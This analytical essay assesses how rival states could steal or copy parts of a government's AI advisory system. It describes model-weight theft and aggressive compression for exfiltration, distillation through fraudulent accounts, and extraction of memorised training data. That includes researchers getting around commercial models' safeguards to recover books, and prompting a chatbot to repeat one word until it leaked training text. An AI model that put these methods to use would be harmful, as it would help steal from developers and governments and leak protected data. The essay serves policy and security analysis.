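# Which parts of a state's AI advisory system can be stolen or copied

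## What is a state's AI advisory system made of, and what would it mean to copy a part of it?

A state's AI advisory system is an AI model plus the information, software, staff, procedures and trust that allow it to inform a government's decisions. The United States began building pieces of one in 2017, partly because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Since then armies and cabinets have added large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can summarise documents, draft options and answer questions in ordinary language. If such a system lets one government decide better than a rival does, the gap between the two is its advisory edge. The rival will want to close that gap and could try to do so by stealing or imitating the system. How much of the gap this would close depends on which part the rival takes, because some parts are computer files,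 some are people, and at least one, trust, is a state of mind.

### One question, from the satellite to the decision

Suppose a prime minister asks whether a neighbouring state will blockade her country's main port within two months. Much of the machinery needed to answer her exists in the Maven Smart System, the US Defense Department's main AI platform, which the data company Palantir builds.

Before she asks anything, satellites are photographing the neighbour's naval bases, receivers are recording its radio traffic, and an agent in its shipping ministry is reporting odd instructions to the coastguard. These are the intelligence feeds, and a large military runs many of them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the journalist Katrina Manson's figure that the US command for the Middle East fed Maven from 179 data sources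 in 2024. A feed is a *flow*, which someone has to keep tapping, since last month's photograph of a harbour does not show where the ships are today. A *stock* is a body of information that someone can copy once and keep, such as ten years of old photographs.

The data store holds the old photographs and records that only the government has, such as minutes of earlier crises, diplomatic cables and its own war plans. In CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias proposed that White House staff optimise a language model on the council's "Summaries of Conclusions", which chart past debates between departments, and use it alongside new intelligence estimates. This was advice to an incoming administration about something vendors could build, so it shows what data the tool would use but not how well it would work. Assembling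 such a store takes more labour than an outsider would guess. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Even if those numbers are rhetorical, they suggest that the systems for assembling data are worth something on their own.

In *retrieval*, a search program finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question, leaving the model unchanged. One of Maven's tools similarly lets users run analyses on documents they upload. *Fine-tuning* changes a finished model by training it further on chosen data. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the Pentagon wanted to train models from OpenAI and xAI on classified surveillance reports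 and battlefield assessments inside a secure data centre. Experts worried that the models might then reveal names or other secrets to staff without the clearance to see them. Retrieval carries less of that risk as long as the search program checks who is asking, because the secrets stay in the document store.

The *model weights* are files of learned numbers that, together with the code to run them, make up the trained model. The developers of most leading models keep these files on their own servers and sell access, but anyone can download and run an *open-weight model*, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the port case, the model takes in the question and the fetched documents and produces an estimate, such as a 30 percent chance of a blockade, with reasons.

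The model rarely does this in one pass. The *scaffold* is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory and checks. Here it might have the model query a ship-tracking database, compare the fleet's movements with past exercises, and answer the question five times so that a wide spread of answers sets off a warning. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous US official gave an idea of the scaffold's value, claiming to finish in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, work that takes four hours on government systems. The Defense Department's own chat platform also offers frontier models, but the official could not build agents on it or connect it to an inbox. This is one person's guess, and the models may have differed too, but the complaints were all about the scaffold.

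An analyst then checks the estimate. She knows that the neighbour's navy holds an exercise every spring that looks like a rehearsal for a blockade, and she has a feel for when this year's looks different. That feel is *tacit knowledge*, a skill that people have but cannot fully write down. Working with the model is partly a tacit skill too. Another official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly "to force that learning, because it's a different skill."

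Her conclusion has to reach the prime minister in a form she will read. The *institutional integration* is the accounts, permissions, forms and habits that carry a model's output to the right desk. Pentagon officials, for example, have often used Maven and its language models to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to a source quoted in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Corps replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application and is encouraging commands to designate someone to lead the system's introduction.

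Finally, the prime minister reads "30 percent" and has to decide whether to move minesweepers. Her decision depends on how much she believes the number. *Calibrated trust* means relying on an adviser as much as its reliability on the question at hand justifies. For instance, if the record showed that the system was good at counting warships but poor at guessing the neighbour's intentions, she would have calibrated trust if she relied on its count and discounted its guess.

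### Systems that exist

Maven is the largest of the public examples. It grew out of the 2017 project, and Palantir took over as main contractor after Google withdrew in 2018. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved line in the defence budget, by the end of September. In October a new licence opened it to every Marine command. NATO bought a version in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June 2026, according to Reuters reporting in TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, though Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces.

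Maven is mainly a tool for finding and striking targets, and the best evidence for it concerns speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. This is good evidence about how well Maven moves information, but weak evidence about whether it helps leaders decide more wisely. The language models it uses come closer to giving advice. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. The Pentagon replaced the supplier of those models during 2026 and kept the platform, so the model can at least be separated from the system around it.

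The US Army War College has tested a system closer to a strategic adviser. William Barry, who developed it, and Blair Wilcox, an Army strategist, described the trial in War Room (2024), the college's online journal. The system advised 23 two-star generals in a wargame about a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. When one participant asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective, the system calculated about six hours and suggested ways to ease the movement. A Marine officer then proposed a change to the plan. In a separate seminar, an instructor asked the system for the day's three main lessons, wrote them on the whiteboard, and noticed that two principles were missing and one needed clarifying. Barry and Wilcox count this as a success for human and machine together. They may be right, but they were judging their own project and report no comparison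 with a group that worked without the system. They describe it as still in development, and it is unclear whether any headquarters later adopted it.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving AI a formal role in government. In June 2025 its prime minister announced, in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*, that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026. This seems to have happened on schedule. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the system was deployed across all federal boards from that month, and Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes its board membership in the present tense. On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved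 a "Cabinet AI Advisor" consisting of 32 specialised advisers. They analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact and make recommendations to ministers around the clock, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026) from WAM, the state news agency. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) reports that the cabinet also approved a governed procedure for issuing decisions with the AI's support. Two weeks later Abu Dhabi's own executive council held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). Most of this information comes from the government itself, and it shows that the systems have an official role but not how good their advice is or how often ministers follow it.

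Nobody has shown publicly that any of these systems is superhuman, meaning that it gives better strategic advice than the best human advisers. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* calls systems that anticipate geopolitical shifts with high accuracy "largely aspirational", but the article dates from early in the second Trump administration and models have improved a great deal since. A government could be hiding a better system. There is mild evidence against this for the American military, since a senior official told Harper's conference audience in September 2026 that the department was short of secure computing power and could not use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. Any claim about stealing a superhuman adviser is therefore an inference from weaker systems.

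### Three tests for each part

The first test is whether a rival can obtain the part at all. The usual worry is that a rival will steal a model's weights, but there are less obvious methods. One is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival with ordinary customer accounts could ask a commercial model a hundred thousand questions about naval crises and train its own model on the answers. A rival can also acquire *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and design know-how used to build models, as distinct from the finished weights. One example is the discovery that models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, which an engineer can remember and pass on to a rival.

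The next question is whether the part works in the rival's hands. A *complement* is an asset that makes the model more valuable. The live ship-tracking feed is a complement in the port case, since even the best model cannot count ships it has no data on. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), written by a data scientist and a National Security Agency strategist for a US military journal, lists the common ways in which such projects fail: the data are poor or missing, the computing infrastructure cannot cope, the model never leaves the laboratory, nobody integrates it properly into operations, or the users lack training. These failures happen in organisations that built the system themselves, and a thief would presumably face the same problems with fewer people who know how to solve them. But the article also argues that a military needs only a model that is good enough for the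 task and well matched to the data, not the most advanced one. A rival that already has good data and practised staff may therefore need only the missing piece.

The remaining test is how fast the part loses value. Grossman and Goldman describe how Google's competitors had no access to its methods for processing enormous data sets until an open-source equivalent, Hadoop, appeared. By then Google had moved on to the next generation. In the port case, the ships' positions are out of date within days, while a file on how the neighbour's admirals behaved in past crises might stay useful for years. Models fall somewhere between. Vincent reports that the Pentagon's technology chief told reporters the leader among AI companies changes every month, perhaps every week. He had a decision to defend, but his description of 2026 is fair.

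A part's value to a rival depends on all the tests together, so one that it can easily steal but cannot use is worth nothing to it. A part that the rival can steal and use but that expires in a week is useful for only that week, unless the rival can keep stealing it.

### Copying a file and hiring a person

A rival that copies a database leaves the original in place. Economists call such goods "non-rival" (a term unrelated to rival states) because one party's use does not use them up. An analyst, by contrast, can work in only one place at a time. Suppose, using invented scores, that the owner's decisions rate 70 and the rival's 50, a gap of 20. If copied data raise the rival to 60, the gap falls to 10 and the owner still decides as well as before. If the rival instead reaches 60 by hiring away the owner's best analysts, and the owner drops to 65 without them, the gap falls to 5.

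A copied file can be a smaller loss than a resignation but harder to repair, because the owner notices a resignation the day it happens and may not notice the copying for years. Copying can also make the owner's file less valuable without altering it. If the neighbour copies the prime minister's assessment and learns that she knows the date of the blockade, it can change the date and make her file wrong. Secrets about an opponent are unusually likely to lose their value this way, whereas a general-purpose model works about as well after someone has copied it.

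Applied to the seven parts, the distinction gives a rough starting position.

| Part | What a rival would have to take | What the owner has left |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A set of files | Its own copy, working as before |
| Scaffold | Code, prompts and settings | Its own copy, working as before |
| Intelligence feeds | Continuing access to each source | The feed, unless the source's target finds it and shuts it off |
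| Proprietary data | Copies of documents and databases | The records, minus their secrecy |
| Institutional integration | Written procedures; the rival must rebuild the rest at home | Everything |
| Trained staff | The people themselves | Vacancies, and whatever the leavers taught their colleagues |
| Leaders' trust | Nothing portable; the rival's leaders need their own experience | Its leaders' trust, unless news of the theft shakes it |

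## Can a rival obtain the model itself?

A rival state can obtain a strong AI model in four ways. It can steal the weights, train its own model on another model's answers (distillation), download an open-weight model, or learn the algorithmic insights behind a competitor's model and use them to build one. Stealing the weights gives the rival an exact copy, while distillation produces a partial imitation. Open-weight models trail the best ones by some months, but they are legal and free. Algorithmic insights make it easier to build a model, but the rival still has to build it.

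Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a leading company's model weights, but the leading American companies seem to lack the defences to stop a capable state that made stealing them a priority. While the best models are on public sale, stealing one would put a rival only a few months ahead of where it would be if it waited for an open-weight model of the same quality. Theft would gain the rival more if the owner was keeping a better model to itself.

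### Stealing the weights

Training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing, but the product is a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model like GPT-4 consists of 1.8 trillion numbers at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough computing power could run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

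RAND counted the file's size as an advantage for the defender, since several terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a few documents. Brown and colleagues tested how far a thief could shrink the file. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that works well immediately, which limits it to about fourfold, but a thief can accept a damaged file and repair it later with more training. The team compressed a small open model, the 1.5-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of what it had originally learned from. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6 percent, about the same as guessing, so the ability must have come from the compressed file. The team calls this 16-fold compression,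 though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14.

Their other results are less striking. A Qwen2 model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent after they shrank it about tenfold, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but they based that figure on comparing the compressed numbers with the originals and did not run full performance tests on the model. If the 14-fold result held for the 3.6-terabyte file, the file would shrink to about 260 gigabytes, roughly the storage of an ordinary phone. It might not hold, since the successful test involved a model about a thousand times smaller. Still, a defender should probably not count on the file's size for much protection.

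RAND lists 38 routes, in nine groups, that could bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. They range from out-of-date software to bribery, planted employees and a military takeover of the building, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Strong defences against one group of routes do not make up for weak defences against another. RAND therefore grades a developer's protection as a whole, from SL1 to SL5, by the most capable attacker it would probably stop.

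| Level | Attacker that the defences would probably stop | RAND's yardstick for the attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access |
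| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure that took decades to develop |

The upper half of this scale is a matter of judgement. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

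On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, were at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose story appeared in Daily Sabah, could not verify the claim. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic had acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the level required. OpenAI replied that the security of its models is one of its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, according to Newsit's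 *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Rosen's statement and Anthropic's admission are better evidence than the unnamed sources, and the admission is probably the strongest because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

If the rating is right, the two companies could probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence service. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, so a government could target an AI company without making it one of its highest priorities.

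The companies could improve their security, but their research would suffer somewhat. Rosen told the Financial Times that they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict which employees see sensitive information. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires four independent layers of security, and its SL5 benchmark requires eight. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly because a company that sells access to a model has to keep the weights on machines that serve customers over the internet.

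These ratings describe companies, whereas a state's adviser may run on a classified network. That network gives less protection if the model is a commercial one. The Pentagon's language models come from private developers, who keep their own copies of the weights, and a thief can target whichever copy is least secure. RAND includes less secure extra copies among its 38 routes for this reason. A version that the government had fine-tuned on its own secrets might exist only on the classified network. Stealing it would take one of the most capable intelligence services, which could not get it through the developer.

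Models have leaked, but no theft by a state has been publicly confirmed. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the news stories of December 2026 describe weak defences but mention no theft. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's language model, which appeared online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. In both cases the source seems to have been someone with permission to use the model, not a foreign intelligence service.

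The lack of a publicly known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The owner may not have noticed a theft either. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark, a code hidden in the weights to identify when and from which server a copy was taken. It survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark would help only if the owner could examine the stolen weights, which is unlikely if a government runs them on its own secret network.

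### Learning from the model's answers

Distillation, which trains one model on the output of a stronger one, requires no break-in. The weaker model can learn from the stronger model's answers and from its grades of the weaker model's work. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

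In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and targeted Claude's coding and tool use. Moonshot also targeted tool use, while DeepSeek targeted Claude's reasoning and its evaluations of answers. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month. One attack Google cited was far smaller, at 100,000 queries to its Gemini model (Uren 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

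On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies (Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three that Anthropic had accused). The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi series. CyberScoop reports that the agencies believed Chinese political leaders tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it, and Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that they thought the government was probably aware of it.

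China denies this. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called it "pure slander", Uren reports. Most of the public evidence is the American companies' own description of traffic on their servers, which outsiders cannot inspect, and these companies would benefit from restrictions on their Chinese competitors. But three companies that compete with each other described the same pattern, and three agencies then endorsed their account, so the accusation is probably at least partly true.

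It is harder to say how much ability passes to the student. The agencies' word "core" implies a great deal. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, makes a weaker claim in Just Security, where he calls distillation part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese models. He has reason to stress the damage, because he is arguing for sanctions against the companies. Yet he concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign adds, and that the gain probably varies with the ability in question and the student company's skill at using the data. Brown and colleagues cite several studies in which student models did much worse than their teachers. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024 and came from researchers, not companies with large budgets, so they may understate what an industrial campaign can achieve.

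If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would total 16 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues give the original training data of Qwen2 as 7 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as much. Even if the exchanges were ten times longer, they could not have supplied most of a student model's general knowledge. The company that trained the student must already have had a capable model, along with the computing power and data needed to build one. The exchanges could still provide concentrated practice in particular skills, such as working through a long problem without losing track, and a small amount of good practice material can improve a model a lot.

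DeepSeek's spending also suggests that it did not simply rely on answers from other companies' models, which would have required less money. Its R1 model caused alarm in January 2025, partly because of a reported training cost of around $6 million. That figure was for the company's V3 model and covered only the final training run, not the earlier research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

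The main obstacle to distilling another state's adviser is access. A student model can learn only from a model that someone can question, and outsiders cannot question an adviser on a closed government network. If the adviser runs on a commercial model, a rival could distil that model and gain some of its general skill. The rival would not gain anything the government had added by fine-tuning on secret records, or see the documents that retrieval supplies. A spy with an account on the closed network could copy individual answers, but 100,000 questions, the size of the attack that Google mentioned, would be hard to pass off as one official's work.

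A government can still get distilled abilities through its own country's companies. According to Just Security, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, has documented dozens of procurement contracts in which China's armed forces bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. If DeepSeek learned from Claude and ChatGPT, those systems probably contain some of what it learned.

### Downloading a published model

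A rival that has neither spies nor a strong AI industry can run an open-weight model on its own machines and adjust it to its own needs, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. If a foreign ministry instead paid to use a foreign company's model over the internet, the company could see the ministry's questions and could cut off the service in a crisis. A downloaded model avoids both risks, and the ministry could fine-tune it on its own diplomatic cables without showing them to anyone.

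A rival that relies on open-weight models will lag behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time open-weight models take to match a score that closed models have already reached. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at about four months in May 2026. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model gives a gap of about three to six months, Uren notes. Moonshot concedes that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but claims that K3 beats some of them, including Fable 5, at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, though this comparison sorts models by country,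 not by whether their weights are public.

These figures don't measure the quality of advice. They come mostly from tests with clear right answers, such as programming or breaking into a practice network, whereas a question like whether a foreign leader is bluffing has no clear answer until later. The lag on such questions hasn't been measured. It could be shorter than four months if recent progress has been mainly in programming, or longer if developers of open-weight models have trained them with the standard tests in mind. The figures also cover only models that the public can use, not any that a government or company might be holding back.

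The lag could also change, because the rival does not control it. Some of the strongest open-weight models come from the companies that the American agencies accuse of distillation, so the lag might grow if American developers found a way to stop the practice. Access to suitable chips also affects the lag. Uren reports that V4 came out late because DeepSeek tried to train it on processors from the Chinese company Huawei, failed, and went back to American ones. Companies could also stop publishing weights, either by choice or because a government made them. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. Even after a ban, the rival could keep using the last good model it had downloaded, because a government cannot recall existing copies.

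### Learning the methods

The remaining way is to find out how the leading developers build their models. The algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have in mind include model design, ways of cleaning the training data, and methods for refining a finished model. Together, such improvements halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold gain each year. A rival whose methods were a year out of date would therefore need around three times as much computing to train an equally good model.

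Such insights are harder to guard than weights because they are spread over program code, internal documents, chat messages, slides for executives and the memories of everyone who worked on them. A developer can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers and forbid anyone to store them on a laptop, a rule that appears as early as SL2 in RAND's scale. Many insights are also short, and participants in the workshop RAND held for the 2026 report thought that some of the field's most important ideas could escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Outsiders can sometimes infer an idea from the finished product, too. Once one company sold a model that worked through a problem at length before answering, its competitors knew that this was worth trying.

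The report lists 44 ways to obtain insights, six of which are specific to insights. Most of the six involve watching or talking to people, or learning from former employees. The 20 participating experts considered several routes feasible even for amateurs, since these depend more on careless staff and badly configured systems than on the attacker's skill. The experts worried most about human contact, such as an employee who says too much at a conference, is open to a bribe, or takes a job with a competitor.

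An idea that fits into three sentences is easy to steal, but a complete system for training a large model may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a thief would need all of it. The report also found that the value of an insight has little to do with how easy it is to protect, so a developer cannot rely on protecting only its few most valuable ideas. At the highest level of protection, staff would work only at approved sites, possibly live there, and accept limits on travel. The experts disagreed about whether this would be worth the disruption to research.

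An insight is also worth more to some rivals than to others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication would not have had a working model, but they could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful, so their advantage would have grown with each generation. Stolen weights work immediately but do not improve.

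Using an insight takes chips, data and engineers who can apply it. China has all of these to some degree, and because it cannot buy enough of the best chips, insights that reduce the computing needed are especially attractive to it. A small state with no AI industry would get almost nothing from the same secret unless it could sell or trade it. If such a state wants an AI adviser within the year, the weights are far more useful.

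### How long a copy stays useful

A stolen copy has the abilities the model had on the day of the theft, and it has no information about later events except what retrieval supplies. Meanwhile, the owner and the developers of open-weight models keep improving theirs, so the copy is worth having only until a free model is as good.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all models improve at a steady rate, that the best open-weight model trails the best model on sale by four months, and that the rival can run its stolen copy immediately. The table shows how many months of progress the copy is ahead of the best open-weight model. In the right-hand column, the owner had a secret model six months ahead of anything on sale.

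| Months since the theft | Copy of a model on public sale | Copy of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months ahead | 10 months ahead |
| 2 | 2 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
| 4 | Level | 6 months ahead |
| 7 | Behind | 3 months ahead |
| 10 | Behind | Level |

Stealing a model that is on public sale puts the rival at most four months ahead of open-weight models, and about two months ahead on average over the copy's useful life. If the rival needs a month to get the copy working, it loses a quarter of that useful life. If open-weight models lagged by seven months, the upper end of the British estimate, the advantage would be larger but would still disappear within a year. Real progress comes in jumps, so an individual theft could gain more or less than this. A theft just before a strong open-weight release would gain the rival little or nothing.

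The comparison changes if the rival can steal repeatedly. An intruder who stays in a developer's network can take each new model as it appears and so keep its copy up to date. This is harder than a single theft, because the owner has more time to notice. A rival can also repeat distillation. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes 18 American models, which suggests that the company went back to distill newer models as they came out, though each time its own model would have learned only part of what was new.

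A few months' advantage could matter a great deal if a crisis broke out shortly after the theft, because the rival would be advising its leaders with the best model in the world instead of an older one. It is unclear how much better its decisions would be, since nobody has measured how much four months of general progress improves strategic advice. For tasks such as summarising reports or listing the options for moving a fleet, the stolen copy could stay useful long after better models had appeared. But by then the rival could do the same tasks with an open-weight model, so it would no longer need the stolen copy.

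An exact copy has one use that open-weight models cannot replace. While the owner still relies on the stolen model, the rival can put the owner's likely questions to its copy and see what advice it gives. In the port example, the neighbour's admirals could describe several versions of their planned exercise to the copy and choose the one it rated least likely to be a blockade. This is an inference, and no public case is known. The method would work only partly, because the owner's version also draws on documents the rival does not have, and it would stop working when the owner changed models. The Pentagon's switch to other language models for Maven would have defeated such a plan, though the Pentagon switched for other reasons.

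Theft matters most when the owner has a model it does not sell. There is some evidence that developers have capabilities they have not made public. Two days before the Financial Times story, the National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread, according to Daily Sabah. The warning concerned mathematics rather than advice to leaders, but it does show that the best models on sale are an unreliable guide to what a state with close ties to a developer could use.

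The easier ways of copying a model mostly fail if it is unreleased. The rival cannot distill the model because it has no account through which to question it. It may wait a long time for an open-weight equivalent, without knowing what that equivalent would have to match. Stolen insights would help only if the rival could train a comparable model itself, which might take many months. The remaining option is to steal the weights, but a state that keeps a model for its own use can guard them much better than a company that serves millions of customers. It can put the weights on an isolated network, give only a few dozen people access and accept the resulting delays, which is close to what RAND's SL5 requires. The rival would first have to find out that the model existed, and stealing it would then probably require one of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority.

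## What comes with stolen weights, and what is left behind?

A thief who takes a model's weights gets what the model learned in training, but not what other software supplies while it runs. If a government keeps its secrets in a separate document store and fetches them when someone asks a question, the stolen file contains none of them. If the government has trained the model on its secrets, some of them are probably in the file, though nobody knows how many a thief could recover. The software around the model, called the scaffold, is ordinary software that a rival would have to steal separately, download or write for itself. On some tests, the scaffold affects results more than several months of progress in models does.

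### Looking secrets up, or learning them

A prime minister's advisory system might need to draw on the minutes of ten earlier crises. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how American agencies would use retrieval for this kind of task. When an analyst covering Iraq asks how many warships are in the Persian Gulf, the system searches only documents she has clearance to see, passes the relevant ones to a commercial model on secure servers, and often erases the question and answer when the session ends. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so someone who copied them would have an ordinary commercial model without the minutes.

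Fine-tuning a model on the same minutes would teach it the government's jargon and might let it connect facts from files that no single search would bring together. But an agency can't restrict a file's contents to certain readers once a model has been trained on them, as it can in a document store. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that an Iraq analyst could ask a model trained on everything for the real names of agents in Asia. Raymond's company prepares documents for retrieval systems, so he gains if agencies are afraid of training, but his argument seems right. An agency could train a separate model for each group of readers, but this would cost more and lose many of the connections that made training attractive.

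If an advisory system uses retrieval, a rival has to steal both the model's weights and the documents the system retrieves. The rival might get the weights from the developer, which keeps its own copy of a commercial model, but would have to get the documents from the government.

### How much text a model can be made to repeat

A model has *memorised* a passage if someone can recover the passage from it. *Extraction* means prompting the model until it reproduces the passage. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this in 2021 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues did it with ChatGPT, a commercial chatbot. They asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever, and it eventually produced word-for-word passages of its training data. The usual test since then has been to give the model 50 tokens of a text it was trained on and check whether it continues with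 exactly the next 50 (about 38 words).

Later work recovered nearly whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, told it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team had to get around their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the numbers can't be used to rank them.

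Harry Potter was an extreme case. The team tried 13 books, most of which it chose because an earlier study had found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them. Even so, most attempts recovered 10 percent of the book or less.

A thief with the weights would be in a stronger position than these researchers, who could only send questions to a company's server. The thief would not face the company's filters and could control how the model chooses each word. The earlier study had that control, because Llama's weights are public, and it reproduced nearly the whole Harry Potter novel from a short prompt.

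Further training makes some of what a model has memorised harder to extract, but not all of it. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports extracting 45.5 percent of a test set of training code from StarCoder2-15B, an open model for programming. After three rounds of fine-tuning on other data, 30 percent of the extractable samples could no longer be extracted, but the rest still could. Someone who holds the weights can also train the model further. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) examines whether an attacker could do this to recover private facts that had become hard to extract, without having any real examples of them. A government that trained a model on secrets by mistake would be unwise to rely on further training to remove them.

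### Novels and classified reports

Copies and quotations of a famous novel are all over the internet, so its sentences appear many times in a model's training data. A sentence from a classified report might appear only once. Repetition tends to increase memorisation, so the Harry Potter result probably overstates what a thief could recover from a typical report. The facts most at risk would be those repeated in many reports. The rival would already know some of these, but they could also include the cover name of an agent who has been reporting for years.

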